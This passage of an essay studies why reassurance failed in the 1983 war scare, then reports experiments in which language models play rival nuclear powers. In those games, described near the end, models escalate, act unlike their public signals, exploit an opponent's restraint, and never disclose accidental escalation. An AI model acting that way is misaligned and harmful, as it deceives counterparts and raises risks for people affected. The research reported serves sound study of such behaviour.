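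The launch agreement made it less likely that a warning officer would mistake a real test for an attack. It would not have prevented the false alarm that Petrov dismissed, because the Americans had launched no missiles. The two governments came closest to addressing Powell's worry in September 1989, when they agreed to give 14 days' notice of one major strategic exercise a year involving heavy bombers. That agreement could have covered a worldwide exercise like Night Train, if bombers took part, but not a staff exercise run by NATO headquarters in Europe.

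### Did the scare change Reagan's policy?

The political scientist Beth Fischer (not the CIA historian Benjamin Fischer) argued in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) that Reagan changed course with the January 1984 speech, more than a year before Gorbachev took power. She attributed the change to his growing fear of nuclear war, caused by the shooting down of flight 007, the television film *The Day After*, a Pentagon briefing on nuclear war plans and then Able Archer. Jonathan DiCicco, in *Fear, Loathing, and Cracks in Reagan's Mirror Images* (2011), gave more weight to the exercise, which he thought helped Reagan see that the Soviets might be afraid of him.

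The dates are a problem for the argument about Able Archer. Reagan ordered the small group set up within a week of the exercise, but the report on nuclear preparations in Poland appeared only in December, and the British warning reached the CIA's leaders in March 1984. Matlock had finished a draft of the speech by mid-December. In *Suzanne Massie's Suggestions*, dated 16 December, Matlock (1983) agreed with Massie, a writer on Russia who advised Reagan, that anxiety about American intentions was widespread among Soviet intellectuals. But in January he judged that Soviet leaders were "not overly nervous" about an immediate armed confrontation. Matlock does not seem to have thought he was calming a government that had just expected an attack.

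Some evidence also suggests that the administration planned to negotiate before Able Archer. In January 1983 Reagan signed a directive that, according to the State Department, set a four-part agenda of arms control, human rights, regional issues and bilateral relations. Shultz told the small group that he had hoped for a series of meetings with Gromyko that autumn, perhaps followed by a visit to Moscow, until the Soviets shot down the airliner. The British *Record of a Breakfast Meeting* (1988) reports that he traced the strategy to his 1983 testimony, which he gave in June, months before the exercise. McFarlane likewise called the January 1984 speech a natural step in a "long-planned shift".

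The minutes of November 1983 support Shultz. Former officials often claim that they had a plan all along, but nobody wrote these minutes to defend his reputation. The directive is weaker evidence, because it also called for pressure on the Soviet system, and a government can plan to negotiate from strength without thinking that its rival needs reassurance. Beth Fischer's broader argument, that a fear of nuclear war affected Reagan's tone, is therefore better supported than the claim that Able Archer changed his policy.

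The scare may have influenced Reagan more in 1984. On 14 June, after reading a letter from Chernenko, he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were plotting against the United States, but "maybe they are scared of us & think we are a threat". He wanted to meet Chernenko and explore this. By then he could have heard about the British concerns and the May estimate, though Casey's alarming memorandum came five days later. In the entry, Reagan considered that the Soviets might be both hostile and afraid, which the analysts had found difficult to do.

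The change in American policy had some effect before Gorbachev became leader. In January 1985, while Chernenko was still in office, Shultz and Gromyko agreed to start new arms talks. But the most convincing concessions depended on a Soviet leader willing to make them. An official who replaced the historian Richard Pipes on Reagan's National Security Council staff told Russian Life (2013) that tensions fell quickly once Gorbachev took power.

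Reagan and Gorbachev met in Geneva in November 1985, although Shultz recalled in The Foreign Service Journal (2016) that Weinberger had tried to sabotage the meeting. They jointly declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Reagan had used almost the same words on his own in January 1984, to little effect in Moscow. Weeks after Geneva, he recorded a New Year's message to the Soviet people (Los Angeles Times, *Text of Reagan's Speech to Soviets*, 1986), which government-controlled Soviet television broadcast.

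## Theories of why reassurance fails between unlike governments

Reagan's sentence about nuclear war hardly changed between January 1984 and the Geneva summit, but Moscow's response to it did. The important factor was how far each government believed the other. Some explanations of such beliefs depend on the two sides having different kinds of government, here multi-party democracies and one-party states. Others would apply to any two armed rivals.

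### The spiral and deterrence models

The political scientist Robert Jervis described two opposite ways for a policy to backfire in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). An MIT OpenCourseWare handout, *The "Spiral Model" vs. The "Deterrence Model"*, compares them. In the spiral model, a government threatens or punishes a rival and expects better behaviour, but the rival becomes frightened or angry and acts more aggressively. The first government decides it was too mild and punishes harder, until two states with minor differences are close to war. In the deterrence model, a government makes a concession and expects better behaviour, but the rival concludes that threats work and demands more. When the government finally stands firm, the rival does not believe it and goes too far. Conciliation is the remedy for a spiral, but it makes matters worse with a rival testing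 for weakness.

Much of 1983 looks like a spiral. According to the handout, leaders underestimate how aggressive their own conduct is, believe that circumstances forced it on them, and assume that the other side knows this. McFarlane's disbelief that anyone could fear an American first strike is an example. Soviet leaders made the same mistake when they called the SS-20 defensive and then treated NATO's response as a new threat. Another cause the handout lists is the belief that other states give in to threats, when they usually resist them. The SS-20 did not make Western Europe more compliant, and it gave NATO its reason for deploying the Pershing II.

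In a spiral, hostility should have kept rising as NATO continued to deploy its missiles after November 1983, but fourteen months later Gromyko agreed to new arms talks. An advocate of deterrence would say that firmness had worked, and could add that the Soviet Union had expanded its activity abroad during the détente of the 1970s. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo, in *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), counts 26 conflicts in which the Soviet Union intervened between 1975 and 1980, though it used direct military force only in Ethiopia and Afghanistan.

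The deterrence model fits Soviet beliefs in 1983 badly, however. It requires a rival that doubts the other side's will to fight, but Andropov thought one should expect anything from Reagan. After Reagan made an early concession by ending the grain embargo, Soviet leaders kept asking for a summit rather than raising their demands.

According to the handout, the choice between the models depends on whether the rival is an aggressor and whether it sees itself as one. The handout suggests that concessions may be safer with aggressors that do not know they are aggressors. The Soviet leadership arguably fit this description. It had invaded Afghanistan, but it remembered 1941 and considered itself the likely victim. NATO could have stood firm on the missiles while the United States stopped flying bombers toward the Soviet border. Stopping the flights would have conceded nothing in the missile dispute,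 so it would hardly have taught Moscow that threats worked.

### How much a concession can prove

Andrew Kydd, another political scientist, modeled reassurance mathematically. In his model, a peaceful state prefers to return cooperation, while a hostile state prefers to exploit it. Trust is the probability that one state assigns to the other being peaceful. A government cannot observe which kind of rival it has, so it watches what the rival does and asks which kind would be more likely to do it.

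Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government thinks its rival is peaceful with probability 0.4. The rival then makes a concession that peaceful states make 80 percent of the time and hostile ones 20 percent of the time, because some hostile states will accept the loss in order to deceive. Out of 100 such rivals, 32 of the 40 peaceful ones and 12 of the 60 hostile ones would make the concession. So 32 of the 44 that made it would be peaceful, and the government should raise its estimate to about 0.73. If peaceful and hostile states made the concession equally often, the estimate would stay at 0.4.

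| What the rival does | Share of peaceful states that do it | Share of hostile states that do it | Estimate afterwards (from 0.4) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Makes a costly concession | 80% | 20% | 0.73 |
| Makes a gesture that suits either kind | 80% | 80% | 0.40 |
| Fails to make the costly concession | 20% | 80% | 0.14 |

The last row shows that a missing concession can also be evidence, but only if peaceful states usually make that concession. Halting the Pershing II deployment would have looked like a defeat to most NATO governments, even peaceful ones. If only 10 percent of peaceful states and 1 percent of hostile ones would have halted it, going ahead should have lowered a Soviet estimate of the probability that NATO was peaceful only from 0.40 to 0.38.

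A leader's initial estimate of the probability that his rival is peaceful matters as much as the concession. A leader who starts at 0.05, as Andropov may have done, should move only to 0.17 after the costly concession in the first row. He would need several more concessions, each providing new evidence, before he thought his rival was probably peaceful.

The more a government would lose by wrongly trusting a rival, the more trust it needs before it holds back. Suppose a peaceful government gains 1 if both sides hold back, loses *c* if it holds back and a hostile rival exploits it, and gets 0 if it arms. If it expects a peaceful rival to hold back, it should do so too when its trust, *p*, satisfies *p* − (1 − *p*)*c* > 0, which means *p* > *c*/(1 + *c*). When *c* is 1, it needs trust above 0.5, so the concession that raised its estimate to 0.73 is enough. When *c* is 3, it needs trust above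 0.75, and when *c* is 9, above 0.9, so the same concession would not be enough.

A peaceful government will hold back from arming only if it trusts its rival. Two peaceful governments can therefore both arm because each expects the other to act on suspicion.

A good signal must therefore require enough sacrifice to deter most hostile states from sending it, but not be so dangerous that a peaceful state dares not send it. According to Yoder and Haynes (2020), who tested Kydd's model in a laboratory, offensive realists think states must assume the worst about each other and so compete constantly. Others reply that a peaceful state should always be able to find a signal of the right size. In 1983, finding one seems to have been hard. Reagan's letters and the end of the grain embargo required too little sacrifice, and halting the missile deployment was more than NATO would accept. Ending the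 border flights would have fallen between the two, but nobody seems to have offered it.

Kydd's arithmetic also leaves out disagreement among observers. The 80 and 20 percent are one observer's beliefs, and another official watching the same act may hold different ones. Yarhi-Milo found that Weinberger never revised his view that Soviet aims were expansionist, even after Gorbachev's costly concessions. An observer like him would have thought a hostile state about as likely as a peaceful one to make those concessions.

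### Does open politics show peaceful intent?

In the 1997 article "Sheep in Sheep's Clothing", Kydd argued that peaceful states should usually be able to recognise each other. Outsiders can watch how a government treats its minorities and weaker neighbours, and they can see more of a democracy because they can follow its debates and elections. This openness makes it harder for a hostile state to pass for a peaceful one, since a democratic government planning a war of conquest would have to hide it from its own legislature and press.

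In 1983, Warsaw Pact staffs understood roughly what Able Archer was, while Western analysts misjudged Soviet fear, as one would expect if open governments are easier to read. But the staffs learned about the exercise mostly from agents and intercepts, and Rupp's reassuring answer came from inside NATO headquarters. Western analysts were wrong even with Gordievsky as a source.

Other facts count against the argument. Kydd's signs include the treatment of weaker neighbours, and the United States invaded Grenada two weeks before Able Archer. Openness also reveals much less about a nuclear strike than about a long war, because a president can order a strike in minutes without asking Congress. A newspaper reader in Moscow could have learned that Americans did not want a war, but not whether Reagan might order a strike. Democracies also keep military secrets. Colaresi (2014), in *Not So Exceptional*,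 notes that even Kant and Bentham, who argued for openness in government, allowed exceptions for national security. The bomber flights of 1981 were secret from most American diplomats.

In a newer version of the argument, summarised in Penn State's *McManus Publishes Article in APSR*, Roseanne McManus and her co-authors say that domestic policies can build trust between rivals better than arms cuts can. Freeing a dissident gives a rival nothing to exploit, whereas a government that cuts its arms may be attacked. A government can therefore change its domestic policies even when mistrust is too deep for arms control, and outsiders may still learn something about its aims abroad.

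This helps to explain why Gorbachev persuaded people whom Andropov had not. It also points to a disadvantage of already being open. Gorbachev could release the physicist Andrei Sakharov from internal exile and relax censorship, but Reagan had no comparable prisoners to free or censors to dismiss. To send a costly signal, Reagan had to rely mainly on military concessions, which mistrust made the most dangerous kind. The Soviet decision to let the Pentecostals leave in 1983 was a small example of a gesture that only Moscow could make.

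Akhromeev accepted foreign inspection of Soviet exercises in August 1986, before Sakharov returned to Moscow that December, which weakens the claim that reform at home had to come first. But Gorbachev had already begun to talk about reform by then, so the military and domestic signals probably reinforced each other.

### When openness produces noise

Bernard Finel and Kristin Lord were less hopeful about openness. They defined transparency as a condition in which outsiders can get information about a government's preferences, intentions and capabilities (quoted in Comor 2002, *Power and Conflict in the Age of Transparency*). According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Too Much Information*, they studied seven crises in which neither side wanted war, from the War of 1812 to the Sino-Soviet border dispute of 1969. Four of the crises led to war, and openness did not usually help. Finel and Lord thought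 that journalists gave more room to belligerent statements than to quiet conciliatory ones, and that a suspicious observer could pick from the mass of statements those that confirmed his suspicion.

The coverage of the "evil empire" speech, which Reagan had aimed at a domestic audience, illustrates this. Lord also saw a danger in accurate information, and *The Limits of Transparency* (Aftergood 2006) quotes her warning that knowing more about other states' military capabilities may show who is vulnerable. When the chief of naval operations told Congress how exposed Soviet forces near Petropavlovsk were, Soviet admirals could learn from a public source that the US Navy knew.

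But several of the worst misunderstandings came from secrecy. The administration publicly kept accusing the Soviet Union of deliberate murder over the Korean airliner, although its own analysts doubted the charge. Had it disclosed their doubts, Soviet leaders would have heard a milder accusation, closer to what they themselves believed. Soviet officers also had to guess what the bomber flights and the fleet's radio silence meant, and neither was part of the noise of public debate.

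Finel and Lord's evidence is also limited because they studied disputes that had already become crises. If openness keeps some disputes from getting that far, their sample would leave those out and make openness look less useful than it is. Lord wrote that transparency is good for international politics on balance, though "unlikely to be an easy route to peace".

### Closed systems and alarming reports

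Another explanation places the problem on the Soviet side. In a one-party state with no free press, officials may find it safer to report what their superiors fear than to contradict them, so leaders hear their own suspicions repeated as news. The rule that KGB stations had to pass on alarming information even if they disbelieved it is close to this, though obeying such a rule is not quite the same as flattering a superior.

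The West compares less favorably than one might expect of democracies. Just Security's *The 1983 “War Scare” and its Relevance for Strategic Competition Today* points out that the CIA also looked for indicators of a surprise attack. American intelligence also had filters, but in 1984 these worked against the British warning and the warning officer's dissent, so American leaders risked hearing too little alarm, whereas Soviet leaders risked hearing too much.

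Soviet records pose a further problem for theories that blame the form of government. The same one-party system produced both the KGB's alarming cables and the General Staff's sober view of Able Archer, so that system cannot explain the difference. East German and Czechoslovak staffs, who served equally closed governments, also wrote calmly about the exercise. The KGB's reporting rule and its officers' ignorance of military routine explain its alarm better.

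Closed government probably did more harm by making Soviet fear hard to believe. When West Germans marched against the missiles, people in Moscow could see that many of them were truly frightened, even though Soviet propaganda encouraged the marches. The Soviet Union had no independent newspapers or protesters whose fear Western analysts would have trusted. The worried questions that Ukrainians asked KGB lecturers went into secret files. Analysts in Washington were left with official statements, which the Soviet government would have issued whether it was frightened or bluffing. By Kydd's calculations, such statements should not have changed the analysts' minds, and they did not do so in May 1984.

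Yet Soviet leaders also chose to hide the better evidence of their fear. They concealed the halt in flying and issued the RYaN orders in secret, much as American commanders concealed their flights. Democratic governments struggled to convey fear too. NATO had said since 1979 that it wanted the Pershing II because the SS-20 frightened its members, but Soviet leaders treated that as a pretext.

### Weapons, secret operations and ordinary bias

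Ken Booth and Nicholas Wheeler, in *The Security Dilemma* (2008), trace the problem to an uncertainty that no government can escape. Most weapons can serve both attack and defence, so a government has to judge what a rival's weapons are for and then decide whether to answer with deterrence or reassurance. Booth and Wheeler ask leaders to develop "security dilemma sensibility", the ability to see that a rival may be acting from fear and that their own conduct may have caused it. Powell showed some of this when he asked how Night Train 84 would look from outside. Their account does not depend on differences between types of government, although they would agree that some governments are harder to understand than others.

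First-strike weapons and short warning times make the uncertainty more dangerous because they raise the loss from trusting the wrong rival (*c* in the worked example). If a Pershing II can reach a command bunker in six minutes, a leader who trusts wrongly may lose the power to retaliate, so he needs much stronger evidence of peaceful intent before he relaxes. *Year of maximum danger?* (2000) also considers features of both sides' forces that might have increased anxiety about a surprise attack. This explanation fits Soviet fears about the coming years better than it fits the KGB's search for signs of an attack, which began two years before the first Pershing II arrived.

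Secret operations fit the earlier date better. The bomber flights began in February 1981 and gave Soviet officers a worry that public diplomacy could not answer. Dmitry Adamsky, an Israeli scholar of strategy, blames American policy most directly. In a summary reproduced by the Rising Powers Initiative, he argues that the American deterrence strategy came close to turning a NATO exercise into the prelude to a "preventive Soviet attack". His criticism of American strategy has good support, since American planners intended to unsettle Soviet commanders and Soviet forces did react unusually. His claim that an attack was close goes beyond the evidence, because nobody has found a Soviet official who proposed one. American operations also cannot explain everything, since Andropov was already warning of nuclear war while Carter was president.

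The remaining explanation is ordinary bias. *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations* attributes many failures of cooperation to policymakers who have compatible aims but misjudge each other's motives. To examine how this happens in practice, Yarhi-Milo read more than 30,000 documents on how British leaders judged Hitler in the 1930s and how the Carter and Reagan administrations judged the Soviet Union. She found that political leaders relied on their prior views and on vivid impressions, above all from meeting their opponents, while intelligence agencies relied on counting weapons.

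The Carter administration shows how prior views can lead members of the same democratic government to interpret the same Soviet acts differently. In 1978 the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, saw the Soviet role in Ethiopia as part of a larger design, while the secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, saw an attempt to exploit an opportunity. Carter wavered until the invasion of Afghanistan, which he took partly as a personal betrayal by Brezhnev, whom he had met in Vienna six months before. Vance still thought the Soviet motive was mainly defensive.

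Reagan fits the pattern too. He had not met a Soviet leader at the time of the war scare, and his opinion of Soviet aims changed during his meetings with Gorbachev. Vivid impressions can also mislead, as they did when Neville Chamberlain came away from Germany in 1938 convinced that Hitler would keep his word. A summit in 1983 might therefore have made Reagan and Andropov more confident in their judgments of each other but no more accurate.

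The CIA and the KGB each expected the other side to grow bolder as it grew stronger, and each thought the other side was gaining. In 1979 the CIA's director, Stansfield Turner, predicted that the Soviet Union would seek political advantage from its growing military superiority over the next three to five years. Two years later the KGB was comparing the strength of the two blocs, and Andropov was telling Mielke that the Americans wanted to become strong enough to win without a fight. Mirror-imaging may have added to the error, since each service assumed that its rival assessed military strength the same way it did. This is some of the best evidence that open governments can also misjudge a rival in this way.

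The observers in Yarhi-Milo's study were all democracies judging non-democracies, because the records of non-democracies were not good enough to study the reverse. She can show that officials within one government disagree, but not whether a one-party state misjudges other governments more often than a democracy does, or in a different way.

### Comparisons that would separate the explanations

The United States and the Soviet Union each had the same kind of government in 1977, 1983 and 1987, so the difference between their governments cannot by itself explain why fear rose and then fell. That difference might still have made fear harder to dispel once something else had caused it.

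The 1983 and 1987 exercises make an especially useful comparison. During Able Archer 87, Pershing II missiles were in place in West Germany and the Soviet Union was still a one-party state, yet the KGB's summary of the exercise was calm. Weapons with a short flight time were therefore not enough to cause alarm. The relationship had changed, with a treaty on the missiles nearly complete and inspectors already visiting exercises. No KGB summary from November 1983 has come to light, which considerably weakens the comparison, because that summary might also have been calm.

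The Sino-Soviet dispute of 1969, one of Finel and Lord's seven cases, offers another test because both rivals were communist one-party states. That October, Chinese leaders left Beijing because they feared that the arrival of a Soviet delegation for border talks was cover for a surprise attack. Their fear closely resembled the Soviet suspicion of Able Archer. The case shows that such fears can arise without a democracy on either side, but it doesn't rule out the idea that closed governments are prone to them, because both governments were closed.

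Testing whether reassurance fails because governments are unlike would require two democracies that were armed rivals with little warning time, and history has hardly produced a clean example. India and Pakistan both had elected governments when they tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and fought at Kargil the next year, but the Pakistani army kept control of the country's nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France trust one another, but they are also allies, so their trust may have little to do with their elections.

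The most telling comparison may be between the KGB's reporting on NATO and its reporting on China in the early 1980s. If its officers followed the same rules and were just as alarmed about Chinese preparations for war, the fault would lie mainly in the Soviet system of reporting. If they were alarmed only about NATO, then American weapons and operations, or Soviet beliefs about capitalist states, would explain more. The files needed to settle the question are in the KGB's archives in Moscow.

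## Experiments on how people and AI models read a rival's signals

Historians cannot rerun 1983 with a different government in Moscow or a larger American concession, but experimenters can change one such detail at a time in surveys or invented crises. At first their subjects were all people, mostly ordinary citizens. Since 2024 researchers have also run simulated crises in which language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text, play the leaders of rival states.

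### Who believes a concession

*The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) tested the usual assumption that a costly signal conveys the same information to everyone who sees it. It reports two survey experiments on the American public about the 2015 agreement in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The people most likely to change their minds were those who needed reassurance least, so costly signals pushed opinions further apart. The paper's explanation is that people accept evidence that fits their general outlook and look for faults in evidence that does not.

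Kydd's arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one official thinks a rival is peaceful with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.3. If both believe that 80 percent of peaceful states and 20 percent of hostile ones would make a certain concession, then after seeing it the first should move to 0.90 and the second to 0.63, which narrows the gap between them. But if the second official suspects a trick, much as Weinberger did, and thinks that 55 percent of peaceful states and 45 percent of hostile ones would make the concession, he moves only to 0.34, and the gap widens from 0.40 to 0.56.

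In *Quick on the Draw*, a survey experiment on a representative sample of Americans, respondents saw the mobilisation of even a small part of an army as hostile, but did not see the removal of even a large part as conciliatory. If Soviet officials judged in the same way, they would have given NATO's withdrawal of old warheads little weight compared with a few bomber flights. Some of this scepticism may be reasonable caution, since troops that leave can come back and trusting the wrong rival can be disastrous.

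In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon surveyed members of the Israeli parliament, the Knesset, about two ways a leader can show resolve. A leader can tie his hands, for example by making a public threat that would be embarrassing to abandon, or sink costs by spending something he cannot recover. Both raised the members' estimates of a leader's resolve, as they did among the public, though members with different views on foreign policy found the signals credible to different degrees. This is some of the better evidence that politicians notice what a leader risks or gives up by sending a signal. But the study concerns willingness to fight, and an official who believes a rival's threats may still doubt its promises.

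Leaders also rely on advisers. In a large experiment, Kertzer and his co-authors found that groups began with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and changed it less when new information arrived. American agencies were similarly reluctant to change their view in their estimates of May and August 1984, though they were judging Soviet fear and the experiment was about resolve.

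### Seeing the crisis from the other side

If leaders misread each other because each sees only its own fears, one remedy is to have them imagine the rival's point of view. Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek tested this in *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (2024), with parallel survey experiments in China and the United States. They found evidence of the security dilemma in how both publics judged the two countries' actions. Perspective-taking helped less than scholars had hoped. Its effect depended on what respondents already believed, and it could make matters worse. People who already think a rival is aggressive may find more reasons to fear it when they imagine its point of view.

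Abbe (2026), in a monograph for American policymakers and officers on how Chinese and American people perceive each other, also warns that treating empathy as a cure for misperception is risky. RYaN's list of indicators is an example, since the KGB's researchers were trying to see war preparations from a Western government's side and still fell into mirror-imaging.

The Chinese and American publics live under different kinds of government, and the security dilemma appeared in both, which counts against the idea that only one kind of society falls into it. The experiments do not show whether people find reassurance harder to believe when it comes from a government unlike their own. The Iran experiments concerned a single rival and the Chinese and American ones a single pair, so neither can separate the effect of a rival's form of government from that of its power or history. A cleaner test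 would describe the same concession to all respondents but tell half that the rival was a democracy and half that it was a one-party state. Some respondents would still assume that the democracy was an ally, so the researchers would also have to specify whether the rival was an ally.

### Payne's nuclear crisis games

The first well-known crisis simulations with language models date from 2024. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises one in which five models played eight nations over 14 simulated days, and all five were prone to sudden escalation.

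In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had AI models play longer games and recorded their reasoning. He used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, which made 21 games and 329 turns. The models led two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. Both sides then simultaneously chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to the nuclear destruction of cities. Payne scored these from −95 to 1,000 but showed the models only verbal descriptions.

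Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of the games, counting any action scored 450 or higher. Two of the options above that line are threats against cities, so the share of games with an actual nuclear strike may be lower. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lower step that the simulation raised. Payne had built in accidents, so at nuclear levels a player's action had a 5 to 15 percent chance of coming out one to three steps higher than intended, and only that player would know it was unintended.

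| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of its games in which it reached 450 or higher | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Share of its games in which it reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 14%, both times by accident | 7% |
| Actions that matched its public signal | 72% | 75% | 50% |
| Average error in predicting the opponent, in points | 85 | 97 | 149 |
| Average tendency | Overestimated aggression by 6 | Underestimated it by 43 | Overestimated it by 55 |

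Nuclear escalation seldom made the other side back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25 percent of nuclear-level actions, which include signalling alone. For actions scored 450 or higher, the paper gives 18 percent in one place and 14 percent (4 of only 28 cases) in another.

The models' worst predictions came when a deadline approached. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four against the other models. In games with a deadline, it escalated sharply and won six of eight. Gemini twice relied on GPT-5.2's record of not carrying out its threats, and GPT-5.2 then struck. In one of those games, Gemini had written that the empty threats might be hiding preparations for a real attack, yet it still predicted only another threat. The American estimate of May 1984 similarly raised the possibility of Soviet fear but discounted it.

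GPT-5.2 also misread Claude. Claude usually did what it had signalled when the stakes were low, but went beyond its signals in 60 to 70 percent of its more escalatory moves. GPT-5.2 attributed this to poor self-control. Payne thinks GPT-5.2 was projecting its own preference for consistency onto an opponent that was exceeding its signals on purpose. GPT-5.2's written reasoning fits that interpretation, though a model's explanation is not a reliable guide to what produced its choice.

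### Whether the models accepted reassurance

Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model ever chose one. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which the models did 45 times, or in about 7 percent of choices.

The models did sometimes expect an opponent to hold back, and they took advantage of it. Opponents rated GPT-5.2's resolve "highly credible" more often than the other models', and in games without a deadline they expected restraint from it and escalated. In one game Claude's instructions included a warning that the enemy was about to launch a first strike. Claude noted that the intelligence had significant gaps and only moderate confidence, and returned its forces to their starting positions. This reassured Gemini, which de-escalated, and Claude then gradually escalated and won.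 Only GPT-5.2's game against itself stayed calm, lasting 40 turns without either side going beyond nuclear signalling.

The rules explain much of this. Each turn, the side that had escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Some scenarios also told the players that backing down would make their allies defect. The game had no outcome that both sides could prefer to winning, so it could not include the peaceful states in Kydd's model. Players saw each other's signals only after both had moved, so a promise of restraint could not reassure an opponent in time to affect that turn. Payne suggests that training may have made escalation easier for the models to learn than surrender, or that the models may have treated every concession as ruinous for their reputation. Both are possible, but a human player trying to win under these rules might not have conceded much either.

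The accidents are stronger evidence about misreading, because an honest explanation could have helped the player who gave it. Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. Payne's instructions prompted the models to consider telling the other side about an accident, but none did. Their opponents treated the accidents as deliberate aggression.

### Single questions, human players and messages

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, obtained much more cautious answers. They gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation, and collected about 380,000 answers. They varied the wording and the state the model was advising, and asked every question five times. Fewer than 2 percent of the answers on escalation recommended using a nuclear weapon, while 8 to 22 percent, depending on the model, recommended a nuclear threat.

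Part of the contrast with Payne comes from counting nuclear use per game rather than per decision. His games averaged about 31 decisions. A player with an independent 2 percent chance of choosing nuclear use at each decision would do so at least once in about 47 percent of games that long. Reaching 95 percent of games would take a rate of about 9 percent per decision. The models in Payne's games were therefore probably more aggressive, perhaps because of the rules and the growing pressure of a long crisis, but the gap is smaller than the headline figures suggest.

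The share of answers choosing a nuclear threat or use depended considerably on the state being advised. Averaged over the models, it was 31 percent for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States. The United States, Israel and India, all multi-party democracies, had the three lowest averages. But France was about level with Russia, and China was just below Britain, so the pattern does not closely follow regime type. The models may also have been drawing on real policy, since a quarter of the answers that the researchers checked for China mentioned its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. Because the experiment varied the state that had to decide, it did not test whether a model would trust a democratic rival more. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* describes an earlier study with a different pattern, in which models were most aggressive when they played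 the United States.

Models often changed their answers when asked the same question again. A model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, and for 24 percent it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Payne's 21 games therefore look like a small sample.

The fixed options in Jensen and colleagues' study also hid some of the models' willingness to cooperate. When the researchers reran a few arms control questions with "None of the above" as an option, the models chose it in 14 of 24 cases and proposed conditional cooperation in all 14. Kydd thinks wary governments can build trust through conditional steps, which the original questions had left out.

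Two other recent studies cast doubt on the idea that language models are naturally hawkish. One of them, *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026), compared six models with human players in four simulations of real crises. The models made choices similar to people's in the first rounds and then diverged. In explaining their choices, they stressed stability and cooperation and reasoned little about an adversary's hostile aims. That might make a model easier to reassure, or might lead it to overlook a real threat.

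*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that play became more stable when models representing nations exchanged one short, non-binding message before each move. By Kydd's calculation such messages should change nothing, but they might still help two players who both want to cooperate to coordinate, especially when the game has no announced end. Payne's players had no such exchange before they moved, which may partly explain why they got on so badly.

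### Comparison with the record of 1983

The experiments with people fit some of the record well, especially Weinberger's scepticism. Reagan fits the Iran result poorly, because he was not among those who needed reassurance least, yet he changed his mind about Soviet aims. Unlike a survey respondent, who reads about one agreement and answers within minutes, Reagan had years of meetings and could see whether Soviet officials kept their word.

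Surveys also tell respondents exactly what the rival did, whereas Soviet officers throughout 1983 had to notice an act and then decide whether it was a signal at all. There is no evidence, for example, that anyone in Moscow noticed Minter's restraint. A survey that describes the signal to respondents cannot measure how often signals are missed.

Neither respondents nor models are in danger during an invented crisis. Fear might make a real official quicker to see an attack or more reluctant to act on a doubtful warning, and these experiments cannot show which effect is stronger. Models have also learned from text that includes a great deal of Cold War strategy, probably including histories of Able Archer. When they write about credibility and spirals, they may be repeating the theories that the researchers want to test. Payne answers that different models behaved very differently under the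 same historical framing. The framing therefore did not dictate the outcome, but the models may still have taken their arguments from their training text. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) examines both what models write privately and what they say to each other, and states that it does not aim to show that they behave like real decision-makers.

The models' treatment of accidents resembles the quarrel over flight 007, in which each government accused the other of acting on purpose. But Petrov and Perroots did not treat doubtful evidence as proof of an attack. Claude, which was cautious in the first-strike game, behaved more like them than Gemini did in another game of the same scenario, where it launched an all-out attack on the fourth turn.

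That scenario is the closest to 1983, but its players received high-confidence intelligence that the enemy was preparing to strike and that only the side that struck first would survive. RYaN's officers were still looking for evidence of such an attack. The game therefore tests what a model does after it has been told an attack is coming. It cannot show how a government comes to believe such a warning, which is the disputed question about Moscow.

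The deadlines in Payne's scenarios also differ from the one Soviet leaders faced in November 1983, when the Bundestag voted on the missiles. Losing the argument over the missiles did not threaten to destroy the Soviet state, as defeat did in some of the scenarios, and Soviet leaders could expect to negotiate again.

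## What 1983 does and does not show about military AI rivalry

Several writers have used the war scare as a warning about military AI, mainly because the KGB tried to build a computer system to predict whether an attack was coming. Today they usually apply the comparison to the United States and China, which both want AI for their armed forces and say that people must stay in control of it. Some of the comparison is sound, though not always the parts these writers stress.

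### Who has made the comparison

Steve Blank's *Software Once Led Us to the Precipice of Nuclear War* (2021) describes RYaN as a computer program that compared the strength of the two superpowers. According to Blank, an American entrepreneur, Soviet leaders considered the balance stable while their side scored at least 70 percent of the American total, and by 1983 the score had fallen to 45 percent. He thinks the program deepened their existing paranoia, and he asks what will happen when governments let machine learning shape policy. He also asks whether a model could predict what people intend or would find patterns that aren't there, and whether an official with an agenda, such as Andropov, could bias the data.

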